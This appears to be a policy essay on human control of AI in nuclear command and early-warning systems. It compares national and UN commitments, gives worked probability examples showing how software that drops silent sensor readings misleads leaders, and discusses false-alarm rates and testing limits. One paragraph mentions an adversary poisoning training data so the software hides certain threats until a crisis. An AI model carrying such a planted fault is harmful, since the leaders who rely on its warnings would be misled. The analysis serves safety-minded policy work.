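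The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons were more explicit in December 2026. In the declaration of their first review conference, they warned about AI in nuclear "command, control, communication and early warning systems" and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, 75 countries have ratified the treaty, and another 26 signatories and 46 observers attended the conference.

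All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, so the declaration is a demand from countries that have no nuclear command systems. It does not commit any government that could carry it out, though it may still influence what other governments expect.

### Warning, decision and execution

Software could take over from people at three stages of a nuclear order. Sensors and analysts first produce warnings and assessments. A leader then decides whether to use nuclear weapons. If the leader orders their use, officers check that the order is genuine and carry it out. Governments' promises cover different parts of this sequence.

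In a statement on 16 November 2024, the United States and China, under Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement doesn't mention warning or execution. The two governments may have assumed that control of the decision includes both, but the wording doesn't commit them to that.

The British and French promise covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" makes the promise much broader by extending it to warnings and assessments. The word "critical" weakens it, because each government decides for itself which actions qualify. A government might call the final threat assessment critical but treat the software that discards most of the sensor data as routine, although an error in that software could remove the one reading that would have changed the assessment.

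The United States has made stronger commitments on its own than it made jointly with China. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. The act mainly covers carrying out decisions and gives less attention to warning. A new administration can replace the review but cannot change the act without Congress.

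| Statement | Information behind the decision | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Execution of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 2024 | Not mentioned | Covered | Not mentioned |
| India, 2026 | Not mentioned | Covered | Not mentioned |
| France and United Kingdom | Covered if "critical" | Covered | Covered if "critical" |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Covered if "critical" | Covered | Covered if "critical" |
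| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Not mentioned directly | Assumes that the president decides | Covered |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Covered if warning counts as part of command and control | Covered | Covered |
| Parties to the ban treaty, 2026 | Covered, with early warning named | Covered | Covered |

The entry for the UN resolution depends on how nuclear command, control and communications is defined, and the Assembly did not define it. RSIS includes "situational awareness", and under that definition the Assembly's demand covers warning systems. A government that wanted to exclude them could argue that a satellite is a sensor and does not command anything. The parties to the ban treaty avoided this ambiguity by naming early warning.

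None of these promises includes a way to verify it. Inspectors can count missiles, but no nuclear-armed state is likely to let foreigners examine its warning software. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, describes the UN effort as cautious progress that rivalry and uneven commitments still limit. Published policies would at least let outsiders compare governments' stated practices, and officials could cite their own government's policy when someone proposed automating another step.

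### How software can shape a decision that a person makes

A leader can't read the output of every satellite and radar, so people or software must discard most of it, combine what is left, rank it by importance and summarise it. If software does this, the leader keeps full legal authority to decide but may see only what the software has selected.

Omitting information can be as misleading as misstating it. Suppose four sensors watch the same region. Each detects 90 per cent of real missile launches and gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Before any sensor responds, the chance of a real launch is one in 1,000. One sensor then reports a launch, and the other three, which are working normally, report nothing.

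If the software shows only the alarm, a careful adviser would put the chance of a real launch at about 8 per cent. The odds start at 1 to 999, and the alarm multiplies them by 90 (90 per cent divided by 1 per cent). Each silent sensor is evidence against a launch and multiplies the odds by about 0.1, because a working sensor stays silent for 10 per cent of real launches and 99 per cent of the time when there is no launch. If the adviser also takes the three silent sensors into account, the chance falls to about one in 11,000.

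The information on the leader's screen would be true in both cases, since a sensor did report a launch. But leaving out the three sensors that reported no launch makes an attack look nearly 900 times more likely. Requiring a human to make the decision does not prevent this, because the human would still be deciding from the incomplete information.

Ranking can do similar damage, because a program that sorts reports by how serious they would be if true will put a possible nuclear attack at the top, even if that report has the weakest evidence. A summary may then shorten "one sensor reports a possible launch" to "launch detected". RSIS warns that people under pressure may rely too heavily on AI recommendations because these can look more objective than a human assessment. This automation bias would make the leader less likely to ask what the software had left out.

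Leaders have always depended on other people to select the information they see. A tired staff officer can also leave out three silent radars, and a president has no time to check. Human control of information therefore can't require one person to see everything. But a leader can ask an officer what he left out and why, while a trained model may be unable to give a reliable answer. Its designers can, however, keep a record of what it discarded.

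Workable control over information would therefore be shared among several people. Some of them would need access to the original readings, including those that show nothing, as well as the authority and time to tell the leader that the summary is wrong.

### Whether AI would make warnings better

There is a reasonable case for using AI in warning systems, which, like a vehicle's cameras, produce more data than people can examine. Software could check an alarm against weather records, planned space launches and other sensors within seconds. It might also detect that a sensor was failing before it caused a false alarm. UNRIC's *A debate moves from fiction to reality*, from the UN's information service for Western Europe, says that AI can analyse large amounts of data and detect risks faster, though it discusses military AI in general. The governments that cited AI's benefits for nuclear command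 have given little public detail.

Faster analysis could also give a leader more time to think. Suppose ten minutes pass between the first alarm and the last moment a response is possible. If AI cuts the analysis from four minutes to one, the leader has nine minutes to decide instead of six.

But the leader may not gain those three minutes. Planners who know that analysis takes one minute may set an earlier deadline, or rivals may speed up their own forces because they expect a quicker response. In the resolution, the Assembly expresses concern about "shortened action and response windows". Deen (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making*, describes the related fear that decisions will accelerate to machine speed. RSIS adds that a shorter window leaves less time for diplomacy, which can't be automated in the same way because the other government has to respond.

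A more direct way to gain time is to make the weapons less ready to launch. Every year since 1998, India has proposed a resolution calling for de-alerting, which means keeping weapons so that nobody can launch them quickly. If preparing a launch takes hours, officers have hours to check whether a warning is false. De-alerting works whatever software the warning system uses, but a government that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack may refuse it.

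Errors are a harder problem because real attacks are so rare. Suppose software examines 1,000 events a day, such as bright flashes in satellite images, and mistakes one in a million for an attack. That would be far better than any recognition software in this field has publicly shown, but it would still produce a false alarm about every 2.7 years. If a real attack came once a century on average and the software never missed one, about one alarm in 37 would be real. Cutting the error rate to one in ten million would raise that to about one in five.

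A warning from even an excellent system can't justify using nuclear weapons by itself, so people would have to look for other evidence. Better software still helps, because every false alarm it prevents is one less chance for a frightened person to make a terrible decision.

Engineers would also struggle to prove that the software was that accurate. To be 95 per cent confident that it misclassifies fewer than one harmless event in a million, they would need to run it on about three million such events without an error. At 1,000 events a day, this would take just over eight years of recorded data. The records would have to resemble future events, but they might not include a new type of rocket or unusual weather.

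Testing whether the AI detects real attacks is even harder, because nobody has recordings of a large nuclear missile attack and engineers have to simulate one. RSIS points out that there is little data for training or judging AI in nuclear command systems, and that a system that does well in simulations may perform poorly in real operations. This problem, called domain shift, also affects recognition software on vehicles, but in nuclear command systems engineers have hardly any chance to discover it through use and correct it.

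An enemy could also try to corrupt the software, for example by altering its training data so that it ignores certain threats. The fault might stay hidden until a crisis. RSIS says that the secrecy and isolation of nuclear command systems make it essential to verify their AI. That isolation probably makes tampering harder, but it also limits how many people can look for the damage.

Software can add a note below an alarm, such as "this sensor gave a similar false alarm last month", which gives people a reason to check and leaves the alarm visible if the software is wrong. People lose that check if the software suppresses the alarm or announces an attack. The governments that voted against the resolution could get many of the benefits they described from software that only adds notes, while keeping people in control of the information as well as the decision.

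### From a vehicle's report to a nuclear decision

No public evidence seems to link AI on tanks or other combat vehicles to decisions on nuclear use. No published account of ATLAS, the Barak, the Ivy Sting exercises or the Stryker reconnaissance vehicle describes a connection to nuclear command, control and communications. A direct connection would serve little purpose, because a tank's camera can't detect a missile launch on another continent.

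A report that people or software pass upwards could link an armoured vehicle to nuclear command. For example, a reconnaissance vehicle might detect radiation during a war between nuclear-armed states. The crew would report a possible hazard to its operations centre, and the report would pass through division and corps to the capital. At each level somebody would shorten it, because the people above have more to read and less time.

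If the report passes through five headquarters, and each preserves the words "cause not established" nine times out of ten, those words will reach the top only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). Otherwise, the leader may read about radiation on the battlefield without learning that a damaged laboratory or a faulty detector could explain it. Software that always copied those words would do better than the human staffs, but software that wrote its own summary might do worse.

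The Assembly's resolution doesn't clearly apply to this case. Neither the vehicle's detector nor the division's shared map is part of a nuclear command system, but either could supply a fact that informs a nuclear decision. Pakistan may have had other reasons for abstaining, but its complaint that the text left out risks beyond command systems has some merit here. The British and French wording is more useful because it covers any action that informs the decision, whichever system performs it.

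Target recognition could itself create a nuclear danger. Some missile launchers can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, and correctly labeling a launcher doesn't reveal which kind is on board. If artillery destroyed one that carried nuclear weapons, the other side's leader might believe that an attack on its nuclear forces had begun. Even careful warning software might not prevent that mistake, because the explosion would be real. An army could reduce this risk by requiring a senior officer to approve any strike on such a launcher, even when the label is right.

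For reports that do go up the chain of command, a human check is most useful where a message leaves the ordinary military network and enters the nuclear one. An officer there could refuse to forward a vehicle's alarm as evidence of an attack until he had seen the original reading, learned which other detectors had not gone off and asked whether anyone had tested a sample. Forces near the vehicle would already have their warning, so the delay would not leave them unprotected.
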